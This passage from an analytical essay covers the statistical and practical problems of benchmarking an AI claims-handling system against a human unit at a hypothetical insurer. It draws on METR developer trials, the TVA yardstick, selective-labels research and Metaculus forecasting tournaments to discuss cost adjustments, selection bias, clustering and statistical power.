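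Some of the remaining differences favoured the people. The baseline was the best human attempt, while the model's figure averaged six runs per task. The experts also had between 4 and 16 paid hours to read about the field before they started. A human attempt cost an average of $9,123, including salary, compared with $282 for one by Opus 5.5. The limit on computing didn't count the model's reasoning, so a model could keep thinking until time ran out.

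Sharing a coding agent made the comparison cleaner, but it could have put models that normally write their own code at a disadvantage. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn let the older Opus 4.8 write its own code as well. Its efficiency was 0.80 times the experts', compared with 0.84 when it used the separate coding agent, so using that agent probably didn't lower its efficiency much.

How much the researcher knew about the goal seems to have mattered more. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts never attempted this harder version, so 0.54 understates how well the model would compare with people given equally little information. Most of the insurer's work resembles the harder version, because handlers don't find out each day which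 settlements were right.

TasteVal also shows that apparent progress depends on the measure. The leading models' efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023. An insurer that tracks how efficiently its AI reaches the human standard could therefore see rapid progress while the quality of its best settlements improves much more slowly.

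### What human baselines leave unreported

Even a careful comparison is hard to use if nobody records the conditions. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations against a checklist covering their design, execution and reporting. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though researchers often use them to call a model "super-human".

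*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, offers an example of good documentation. It calls for reports to state how many people took part, how they qualified, how researchers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. These requirements are modest, but one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that published accounts often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week.

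Who takes part in a comparison often depends on money. A researcher studying legal work said that lawyers' time was too expensive, so the study used law students. An insurer might similarly be tempted to staff its human unit with trainees, which would make the AI look better than it would against the experienced handlers it replaced. Stating the unit's qualifications in the report would at least warn readers.

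### The Tennessee Valley Authority's disputed yardstick

Adjusting for cost gets harder when the two sides keep different kinds of accounts, as happened in the United States in the 1930s. State regulators based private electricity companies' prices on their costs, but had no competitor to compare them with to judge whether those costs were reasonable. In a 1932 campaign speech, Franklin Roosevelt argued that publicly owned power could serve as a "yardstick" for the companies. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government corporation, the following year. According to *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025), David Lilienthal, one of the TVA's first three directors, pushed it to put electricity ahead of its other work.

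The companies objected that the yardstick was unfair. Time's *Utilities*, a magazine article from the period, gives their argument that a public body's rates can't be compared with a company's because the public body pays no taxes or interest on its investment and sets nothing aside for equipment that wears out. The TVA tried to answer this criticism in advance. A public body can do so by including these expenses in its rates as if it had to pay them. The TVA's defenders could also point to the wholesale price it offered small towns such as Tupelo, Mississippi, which was comparable to what neighbouring private systems charged one another.

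Such adjustments work well for taxes, since anyone can calculate roughly what a private company of the same size would owe. Interest is harder to adjust for. Lenders charge governments less because taxpayers carry the risk, and it isn't obvious whether the yardstick should use the government's rate or a company's. The problem persists to some degree, as Welton and colleagues note that many investors today believe the government implicitly backs the TVA's bonds, although they have no formal guarantee.

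Shared costs are a worse problem. The TVA was responsible for navigation and flood control as well as electricity, and one dam can serve all three purposes. Suppose a dam costs $100 million. If an accountant assigns 40% of the cost to electricity and the interest rate is 3%, the annual interest charge is $1.2 million. If the share is 80% and the rate is 6%, the charge is $4.8 million. An accountant could defend either figure, and more careful bookkeeping would not show which was right.

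Better accounts also could not show what a private company should have achieved. The TVA relied on dams and burned no coal in the 1930s, but demand outgrew the rivers, and by 1955 it was burning twelve million tons a year. A well-run company with no suitable river could not have matched the early TVA's costs.

The insurer has a similar problem with the AI's price of £2 a claim. The supplier may be selling at a loss to win customers, and the price may exclude the insurer's own spending on computer systems. Management should compare costs using a low and a high estimate for each side. If the better choice depends on which estimates are used, management can't decide on the basis of cost.

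### What a slower unit can match

Twenty handlers can follow the same rules as the AI, work from the same frozen files and be scored blind in the same way, all at little cost. They can settle claims individually or in groups, as long as management gives the AI an equivalent number of attempts. They can also work without AI, but only if someone keeps checking that they do.

Human handlers can't work within the AI's usual budget of £2 a claim, because that pays for less than five minutes of their time. The insurer can instead give the AI the unit's budget of £100 a claim, which would cost at most £50,000 for 500 of the unit's claims. If the AI then outperforms the handlers, it probably does worse in ordinary use because the insurer lets it spend so little. If it still does worse, management has to look for another explanation, which could be agency loss or a lack of ability.

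Some work is only useful if it is done quickly. A suspicious payment needs to be stopped before it leaves the account, and a family whose house has flooded needs a hotel that evening. A human handler who reaches the file days later can still show what the right decision would have been, but the human unit's waiting times are not a standard for how quickly the AI should have made it.

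## Which cases reach the human unit, and how does that bias the result?

Even if the AI and the twenty handlers follow the same rules and have the same budget, comparing their error rates can mislead the insurer if the two sides get different kinds of claims. A handler who spends the year on cracked windscreens will probably make fewer mistakes than one who spends it on house fires. Selection bias is an error in a comparison caused by differences in the cases each side handles or the people on its staff. It can happen without anyone cheating, and it can favour either side.

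### How the two sides end up with different claims

A manager who worries about the unit's slow pace may send it simple claims to keep customers from waiting too long, which makes its staff look better. An AI that passes on every claim it can't settle confidently makes the staff look worse. Both can happen in the same company, so management can't safely guess whether the staff or the AI has the easier job.

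Handlers who pick their own claims from a queue may also leave one with 140 pages of invoices for the AI. Such a claim is tedious but not necessarily difficult, and an AI might read the invoices much better than a person would. If people never handle such claims, the comparison leaves out one of the AI's main advantages.

Some customers will ask for a person, perhaps because they are upset or their problem doesn't fit the online form. Dishonest customers may look for whichever is easier to fool, the human unit or the AI.

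The AI may also do work that people would never attempt, such as comparing a repair bill with every other bill from the same garage. The human unit provides no benchmark for that work.

### How the better side can have the worse average

Suppose the insurer sorts its claims into simple and complex ones and finds the following.

| | Errors on simple claims | Errors on complex claims | Share of claims that are simple | Overall error rate |
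|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 10% | 70% | 4.4% |
| People | 3% | 12% | 90% | 3.9% |

The AI has a lower error rate than the people on both kinds of claim, but its overall error rate is higher because 30% of its claims are complex, compared with 10% of theirs. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. If management looked only at the last column, it would wrongly conclude that the people are more accurate.

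Reweighting corrects the problem by working out what each side's error rate would be if both had the same mix of claims. If w_k is the share of claims of type k in the chosen mix, and e_k is one side's error rate on that type, then

reweighted error rate = Σ w_k e_k

With the AI's mix of claims, the people would get 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 12% = 5.7% wrong, against 4.4% for the AI. Easier claims therefore gave the people a 1.8-point benefit, which outweighed their 1.3-point disadvantage in accuracy and produced their original half-point lead. With the people's mix, the AI would lead by 1.1 points. The insurer would normally use the mix of all its claims, which is almost the same as the AI's because the AI settles 99% of them. The people's reweighted figure is less certain than their raw average because it depends heavily on the 1,000 complex claims they settled.

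Reweighting can't correct for a difference that nobody has recorded. Suppose the files show which claims are complex but not whether the customer and a witness gave conflicting accounts. Suppose also that the AI and the people both get 5% of complex claims wrong when the accounts agree and 25% wrong when they conflict. If the accounts conflict in 25% of the AI's complex claims and 35% of the people's, the AI will get 10% of its complex claims wrong and the people 12%, as in the table. The people would then be as good at complex claims as the AI, but no calculation based on the files could show it.

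The categories can also bias the comparison if claims are labelled at different stages. If the AI labels a claim from the customer's form and a handler labels it after two phone calls, a burst pipe that also flooded a neighbour's flat might count as simple for the AI and complex for the handler. The insurer should label every claim when it arrives, using the same rule for the AI and the handlers.

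### METR's trials with software developers

METR randomised to avoid selection bias but still had a good deal of it. Its first trial ran from February to June 2025 and measured how long experienced open-source developers took on tasks with and without AI. The second, which Becker and colleagues describe, began in August 2025 with newer AI tools and a larger group.

Developers in the second trial wrote down each task they planned to do on their own software projects. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took. METR (2026) has data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects.

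| Trial | Change in time per task with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, AI slowed developers down in early 2025 and may have made them slightly faster later that year. Both of the later intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the later figures understate how much AI helped, because a growing number of developers refused to do half their work without it, and they were likely the ones who expected it to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

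Between 30% and 50% of the participating developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks can make the measured saving too low. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand, with AI saving 60% of the time on five of them and 5% on the other five. The average saving is 32.5%, but if the developer submits only the second five, the measured saving will be 5%. Randomising the submitted tasks can't fix this, because the developer has already left out the others.

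Developers also left some tasks unfinished after METR had assigned them. They were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If developers mostly gave up on the harder tasks, the recorded times without AI come from easier work, which again makes AI look less useful than it was.

METR's argument depends on developers having had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up. That isn't obvious, because participants in its first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, though someone who overestimates every saving can still know which will be largest. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least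 an hour, and 5% on the rest.

This supports METR's view only weakly, since TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting, partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not calculate confidence intervals. TFD also made a rough adjustment for the missing work, assuming that half of all the work was missing and that AI helped with that half about as much as in the most favourable cases in the data. This gave a speedup of 20%, which is more an illustration than an estimate because nobody has data on the missing tasks.

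Other problems with the trial could have biased the result in either direction. Developers who ran AI agents often did something else while waiting, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI. METR is probably right that the trial understated the speedup, but can't say by how much.

The trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so its percentages don't show how well AI works alone. But its recruitment problem applies to the insurer too. If management asks for volunteers to work without AI, it may get the handlers who have the lowest opinion of AI, and they may be better or worse at the job than the others. Some good handlers may quit rather than join the unit.

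### What METR measured next

METR's later work mostly avoids asking people to work without AI. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its less formal research updates, included no repeat of the developer trial.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers instead. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on which of three questions was used. Surveys also have selection problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

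METR also looked closely at the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, tested a different solution. Every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly gave each person one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

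Participants in the pilot could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best, and none had to work without it. But because both groups used AI, the pilot measures the difference between two models, not between AI and people. The insurer could use the same design to choose between suppliers, but it would still need its human unit to compare either one with people.

### When a decision hides its own result

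Even when both sides consider the same cases, the insurer may be unable to score both. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the true outcome of a case. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term in 2017, with bail as their main example, and Kleinberg and colleagues studied it further in 2018. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the same problem arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

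D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company learned whether applicants repaid only if its loan officers had approved them. It could therefore check an AI's decision to refuse someone the officers had approved, but not a decision to approve someone they had refused.

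Suppose officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants. The AI would approve 650, including 550 of the same people, of whom 33 failed to repay. Nobody knows whether the other 100 would have repaid, because the officers rejected them. The AI's default rate could be anywhere from 5.1% (33/650), if all 100 had repaid, to 20.5% (133/650), if none had, and better records on the 550 can't narrow that range.

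Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed comparing an AI with the human decision-maker who approves the most cases, since that leaves the fewest unknown outcomes. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues improved on this with a randomised trial in which people make every decision but only one group gets advice from AI. Suppose two groups of loan officers each see 1,000 applicants. The officers without AI approve 600, of whom 564 repay, and the officers with AI approve 650, of whom 605 repay. Because both sets of applicants should include about the same number who would repay, the officers with AI turned away about 41 fewer good borrowers. They also approved nine more bad ones. The company can work this out without knowing what any refused applicant would have done, as long as the way officers decide affects repayment only by determining who gets a loan.

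The same calculation doesn't work for an AI deciding alone, because nobody acts on its decisions. Combining data from both groups of officers narrows the range of its possible performance but doesn't give an exact figure.

Researchers need further assumptions to get an exact figure, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two. The first is that, among cases that look alike in the records, which ones the decision-maker lets through is unrelated to how they would turn out. The second is that every type of case has some chance of getting through. A loan officer who notices that an applicant seems evasive, but doesn't record it, may break the first assumption. A rule that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy breaks the second.

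*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests learning directly from human decisions when experts are very confident. This fills in some missing outcomes, but it assumes the experts were right. That assumption would be hard to justify for an insurer trying to find out whether its people or its AI has better judgement.

The insurer faces the selective labels problem mainly with fraud, because it often finds out whether a claim is honest only by investigating. A paired comparison doesn't avoid this. Suppose the handlers investigate 300 of their 10,000 claims, while the AI would have investigated 350, including 200 of the same ones. The insurer never finds out whether the 150 claims that only the AI picked were fraudulent. It can solve this by investigating every claim that either side picks, along with a random sample of the rest. A court can't easily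 do the same, because that would mean releasing people whom a judge considers dangerous.

### Assigning claims before anyone reads them

The best protection against selection bias is to assign each claim at random as soon as it arrives, before any person or AI has read it. For example, the insurer's computer could send one claim in a hundred to the human unit. On average, both sides would then get the same proportion of complex claims, conflicting accounts and other features, including those nobody thought to record. That protection is lost if the AI flags difficult claims before the draw or if managers can change the result.

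The insurer should also choose the unit's staff at random from handlers qualified to join it. METR considered a similar design in which each developer would use AI for every task or for none. That would reduce the problem of developers holding back tasks, but METR expects that even more developers would refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect a difference. An employer can assign staff to a team more easily than METR can recruit volunteers, though staff can still resign.

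A company that is still introducing AI could also use the branches that don't have it yet as a comparison. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports one interviewee's suggestion that researchers make more use of gradual launches, since companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once. An insurer, for example, could draw lots to decide which branches get AI first. No one would have to give up AI they already had, but the comparison would work only until the last branch switched over.

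### Claims that change hands or never get finished

Random assignment can also fail if claims change hands afterwards. Suppose human handlers and an AI are each assigned 1,000 claims and are equally accurate, so each would get 50 wrong. The handlers then pass their 100 hardest claims to the AI, and either side would get 20 of those wrong. The handlers' error rate falls to 3.3% (30 of 900) and the AI's rises to 6.4% (70 of 1,100), even though the two are equally accurate.

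If the insurer scores whoever finished each claim, the people have 30 mistakes in 900 claims, or 3.3%, and the AI has 70 in 1,100, or 6.4%. The AI looks almost twice as error-prone, although the two are equally accurate. Scoring each claim by its original assignment corrects this, giving 50 mistakes in 1,000 for each side. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis.

When people and the AI really do differ, this method will usually understate the gap, because the AI settled a tenth of the people's claims and those claims can't show any difference between the two. The method measures what happens when management sends claims to a unit that may pass some on. If management wants to know how well people settle claims, it has to stop them from passing any on.

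Some claims may have no result. Suppose the people finish 950 of their 1,000 claims, get 38 of those wrong and abandon the other 50. Their error rate across all 1,000 would be 3.8% if they would have settled all 50 correctly, and 8.8% if they would have got all 50 wrong. If the AI finishes everything with an error rate of 5%, management can't tell which side is better. With only five abandoned claims, the range would be half a percentage point, so it is usually worth paying someone to follow up the last few unfinished claims.

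Such limits don't work as well for time, because there is no maximum time an abandoned claim might have taken. The insurer can compare medians instead. If the people finish more than half of their claims, and the unfinished ones would have taken longer than the median, the insurer can calculate the median without knowing how much longer.

Leaving out failed attempts can have a large effect. METR's time horizons measure how long a task AI can complete with a given chance of success, based on how long the task takes people. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the AI models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, but changes the rate at which they double by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave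 harder tasks to stronger people, which would also bias the results. The insurer would have the same problem if its most experienced handlers took all the complex claims.

### Would a fixed set of claims or higher pay help?

The insurer could prevent either side from choosing its own work by running a paired comparison on a fixed set of claims, such as 500 drawn at random from last month's. If it instead picks claims that are easy to score, the result will apply only to claims like those. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had similar worries about tests of dangerous AI capabilities, where researchers can study only a few of the ways someone might cause harm. A fixed set also becomes outdated as customers, policies and types of fraud change.

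Higher pay should help with recruitment, but nobody knows how much. METR cut its pay while AI tools were improving, so its trial can't separate the two effects. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut.

METR's survey gives a rough idea of the price. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical and an AI model had estimated the salaries. If the insurer's handlers felt the same way and management added 29% to the £50,000 each one costs, the unit would cost another £290,000 a year.

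A well-paid handler may still avoid the claim with 140 pages of invoices, so the insurer has to combine higher pay with random assignment and record every claim that someone passes on or abandons.

### Work that no human attempts

AI can change which work an organisation does, as well as who does it. In a note from May, METR (2026) separates the tasks people did before they had AI from those they choose once they have it. In one example, an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four changing code, and each document or code change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the engineer still writes four documents a day but makes eight code changes.

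A day's work from before AI would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. A day's work with AI would have taken twelve hours by hand, a gain of 50%. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the increase in the value of the engineer's work lies between those figures. The range widens when AI speeds up one type of work much more. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the two figures in METR's example are 67% and 200%.

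METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it cheap. Checking a repair bill against every other bill from the same garage might take a handler three weeks and cost £3,000 at £25 an hour. An AI that does it for £2 hasn't saved the insurer £2,998, because the insurer would never have paid a person to do it.

Such work also limits what management can learn about accuracy. If it makes up 5% of what the AI does and no human ever tries it, the human error rate on that 5% could be anything from 0% to 100%. The human unit's overall error rate on the AI's mix of work could then fall anywhere in a range five percentage points wide, which is far more than the AI's 1.3-point lead in the earlier example. Having people settle more ordinary claims won't narrow that range, and neither will reweighting, because there are no human results for that 5% to reweight.

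The insurer could send some of this work to the unit anyway. Even a few attempts by the handlers would be useful, including any that fail. If they attempt none of it, management can still compare the unit with the AI operation on the other 95% of the work, as long as it reports what it left out.

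## How many cases must the human unit handle?

Assigning claims at random removes bias from the insurer's comparison but not luck, so management needs to know how big a gap between the people's results and the AI's is unlikely to be due to chance.

Statistical power is the probability that a comparison detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, using a test with a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. With those two conventions, the insurer can work out the smallest difference it could expect to find.

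### Why the smaller side sets the precision

If a side's true error rate is p and someone has checked n of its settlements, its measured error rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When the AI and the people handle separate claims, the variances add:

Var(gap) = p_a(1 − p_a)/n_a + p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

Suppose both error rates are about 4% and, for now, that the insurer can check every settlement. Then p(1 − p) is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Dividing this by 10,000 gives the people's part of the variance, and dividing it by 990,000 gives the AI's. The people's part is 99 times as large. The standard error, which is the square root of the total, is 0.197 percentage points.

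The test detects a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gap of that size would pass only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to enlarge it. To pass 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest gap the insurer can detect 80% of the time is therefore 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × 0.197 ≈ 0.55 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the same reasoning for comparisons between language models.

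| People's claims | AI's claims | Detectable gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 990,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | Unlimited | 0.55 |
| 40,000 | 960,000 | 0.28 |

Going from 990,000 AI claims to an unlimited number shrinks the detectable gap by less than a hundredth of a point. Halving the gap takes about four times as many human claims, which for this insurer means eighty people instead of twenty.

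A difference of about half a percentage point across the AI's 990,000 claims comes to about 5,400 wrong settlements a year. Detecting a difference that small takes far more cases than detecting a large one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) based its sample size on an earlier study in which AI alone scored 87.7%, people alone 80.6% and people working with AI 89.3%. For 90% power, it needed 250 questions to detect the difference between people and AI, but 1,500 to detect the smaller difference between AI alone and people working with AI.

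*evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing tests of language models, cites 2020 work showing that many standard language test sets had too few cases to detect the improvements that papers claimed.

### Twenty people, 10,000 claims

The 0.55 figure is calculated as if the unit's 10,000 claims were independent pieces of evidence about human performance. But the claims are what statisticians call clustered, because the same person settles 500 of them and a careless handler's mistakes all count against the human side.

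The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the results within a cluster are. For error rates, it is the share of the total variance, p(1 − p), that comes from differences between handlers, where p is the average error rate. If that average is 4%, even an ICC as small as 0.02 means that handlers' long-run error rates have a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.0384), or 2.8 percentage points. Some handlers would be near 1% and others near 7%.

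If each handler settles m claims, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

With 500 claims each, the divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98, so the 10,000 claims provide only as much information as about 911 independent ones. Using 911 instead of 10,000 in the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.65 points and a detectable gap of about 1.8 points. If the AI made 18,000 more mistakes a year than people would, the insurer would still fail to detect the difference one year in five. In the earlier example, where the people got 95% of claims right and the AI 94%, the insurer would detect the one-point gap only about three times in ten.

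Giving the same twenty people more claims hardly helps. The effective sample cannot exceed 20/0.02, or 1,000, however many they settle. Adding people helps even if the total stays at 10,000 claims. With forty handlers settling 250 each, the detectable gap falls to 1.3 points.

The insurer can estimate the ICC from old records of individual handlers' errors. If their error rates had a standard deviation of 1.4 points instead of 2.8, the ICC would be 0.005 and the detectable gap about 1.0 point.

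Clustering also has effects of this size in tests of AI. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong, so the correct standard error was about three times the one that treats every question as independent. For the insurer, the ratio would be 3.3. Storm claims could also form clusters, as could errors that one AI model repeats across thousands of claims.

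Management can check whether its analysis allows for clustering by comparing two samples that should be the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, using two samples from a single model. The insurer could divide its twenty handlers at random into two groups of ten. With an ICC of 0.02, an analyst who ignored clustering would find a "significant" difference between the groups more than half the time.

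The insurer has to allow for differences between handlers only if it wants to estimate how well people in general would settle its claims. The twenty handlers are then a sample, and the detectable gap is 1.8 points. If the insurer only wants to know whether the AI did better than these twenty people did this year, the differences between them add no random error, and the detectable gap returns to about 0.55 points.

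Tracking change in the gap is also easier than measuring the gap. If the same people stay in the unit and keep the same skills, a lenient handler is lenient in both years, so most of the difference between handlers cancels out. The insurer could then detect a change of about 0.8 points in the gap from one year to the next, even though it couldn't detect a gap of that size in a single year.

### The price of a breakdown

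Managers usually want more than one annual number, such as whether the AI is worse on theft claims or whether it got worse in March. Suppose the insurer has ten equally common types of claim, each with an error rate of about 4%, and divides each type evenly among its handlers.

| Human claims compared | Number | Detectable gap if claims are independent | Detectable gap if the ICC is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
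| All types, one year | 10,000 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| One type, one year | 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| All types, one month | 833 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| One type, one month | 83 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

The last row is useless for most purposes. In a typical month, the people would make three or four mistakes on that type of claim, and the AI's error rate would have to rise from 4% to about 10% before the insurer could expect to notice by comparing it with the human rate. A monthly figure for all claims is more useful, at least for catching a serious failure after a software update.

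Breaking results down also produces false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, an insurer that tests ten types separately has about a 40% chance of at least one, even if the people and the AI are equally good at everything. If it tests every type every month, it should expect about six false alarms a year. Metaculus had this problem when it surveyed the makers of the AI forecasting programs ("bots") in its contests. Of the 33 features it tested for a link with performance, four passed the usual 5% threshold, but none did after an adjustment for the number of tests.

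Checking the same comparison every month and stopping at the first significant result has a similar effect, because each of the year's twelve checks could produce one by chance. Sequential tests account for repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robotics, describes a sequential test that cut the number of robot trials by up to 32% without reducing statistical power or increasing false alarms. The insurer could use such a test to stop early if the AI is clearly failing, and otherwise keep collecting evidence over the year.

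### Harms the unit will probably never see

Some mistakes, such as sending a customer's medical records to a stranger, are so serious that management cares about them even if they almost never happen. Suppose the AI and the human unit each do this once in 100,000 claims. The AI would do it about ten times a year and the unit once a decade, so in nine years out of ten the unit's record would show no such mistakes.

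A record with no cases is weak evidence here. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent claims is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. *Physical AI* gives this rule for robot trials, where 50 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 5.8% at 95% confidence. For the unit's 10,000 claims, a record with no cases would rule out only rates above about one in 3,300. That limit is thirty times the example's rate of one in 100,000, and the unit would need thirty years without a case to lower it to that rate.

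The comparison also couldn't show that the AI was much worse than the people. If the AI sent records to strangers once in 10,000 claims, it would do so 99 times a year. People with the same error rate would still have a 37% chance of making no such errors in a year, so a clean record couldn't show that they were better.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines the same problem in tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. Kaur measures a result by how far it should shift the odds between two possible harm rates. By this measure, 10,000 clean claims give the insurer excellent evidence about common harms, shifting the odds by a factor of about 150 in favour of a rate of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000. But they shift the odds in favour of one in 200,000 over one in 100,000 by only 5%. A single case of harm would be much more informative about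 these lower rates, nearly doubling the odds of the higher one.

Kaur concludes that for rare harms, improving a test helps more than enlarging it. In an invented example, a test provokes harm 90% of the time from a dangerous system and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. One clean result multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. Ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 clean results in a row to shift the odds as much when the choice is between harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. A test that provokes harm equally often from both systems can't distinguish them, however high that rate is.

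The insurer could write fifty fake claims that each invite the same mistake, such as sending medical records to an address that differs slightly from the customer's, and give them to both the AI and the people. This would compare how often each makes the mistake, but it wouldn't measure how often real customers would face that risk. Management can act on the AI's ten real cases without a human benchmark, because it can investigate each one.

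### Settling the same claims twice

The precision of a paired comparison depends on how often the two sides make the same mistakes. If both settle the same n claims, have an error rate of p and share a fraction f of their errors, the variance of the gap is

2p(1 − f)/n

Claims that both sides get right, or both get wrong, cancel out when the insurer subtracts one error rate from the other. Only claims that one side gets right and the other gets wrong remain, and the fewer of these there are, the less the difference between the error rates varies by chance.

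| Share of errors in common | Detectable gap on the same 10,000 claims |
|---|---|
| 4% (what chance alone would produce) | 0.78 |
| 25% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.35 |

With separate claims, the detectable gap was 0.55 points. Pairing therefore improves precision only if the two sides share more than about half of their errors (52% at this error rate). Below that, pairing reduces precision, because the insurer replaces an AI error rate measured on 990,000 claims with one measured on 10,000. This is the earlier condition, ρ above 0.5, applied to errors on individual claims.

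The insurer can avoid the loss by using all of the AI's results. If the AI does slightly worse on the unit's 10,000 claims than on the rest, those claims were probably a little harder than usual, and the insurer can adjust the people's error rate accordingly. If the people and the AI have half of their errors in common, the best adjustment brings the smallest detectable gap to just below 0.5 points.

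This all assumes that the insurer has checked the AI's 990,000 settlements, which it almost certainly hasn't. If checking a settlement takes a thorough investigation, the insurer may be able to afford only 10,000 or 20,000. Checking 10,000 separate claims on each side takes 20,000 investigations and lets the insurer detect a gap of 0.78 points. Pairing, where both sides settle the same 10,000 claims, takes only 10,000 investigations because each one checks both answers, and it lets the insurer detect a gap of 0.56 points if half of the errors are shared. An insurer that has to pay for investigations should therefore usually prefer pairing.

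McNemar's test, a standard way to analyse paired results, uses only the claims that one side got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the AI gets 260 claims wrong that the people get right, and the people get 200 wrong that the AI gets right. If the two were equally accurate, each of these 460 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the AI would usually be wrong in about 209 to 251 of them, so 260 is unlikely to be due to chance.

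The insurer can also run the AI several times on each claim and average the scores, as Miller recommends for language models. This reduces the AI's inconsistency but not the handlers', since a handler who has already settled a claim can't judge it again independently.

Pairing barely reduces the uncertainty caused by differences between handlers. With an ICC of 0.02, the detectable gap stays close to 1.8 points even if the human unit and the AI share 80% of their errors, because the AI's results on a handler's claims can't correct for that handler being unusually careless. Pairing's main benefit is still that both sides handle an identical mix of claims, which matters most when the insurer can't fully trust its random assignment.

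### Metaculus's forecasting tournaments

Metaculus's repeated tournaments show how paired comparisons work in practice with small samples. In each tournament, ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots answer about a hundred of the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus draws these questions at random from those it gives the bots, subject to some scheduling constraints, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It picks the bot team using results from other questions to avoid rewarding luck.

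For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and h is the probability the professionals gave to it. A negative score means the professionals did better. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and an average of −1.25 means about 1% less.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
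|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the last interval follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

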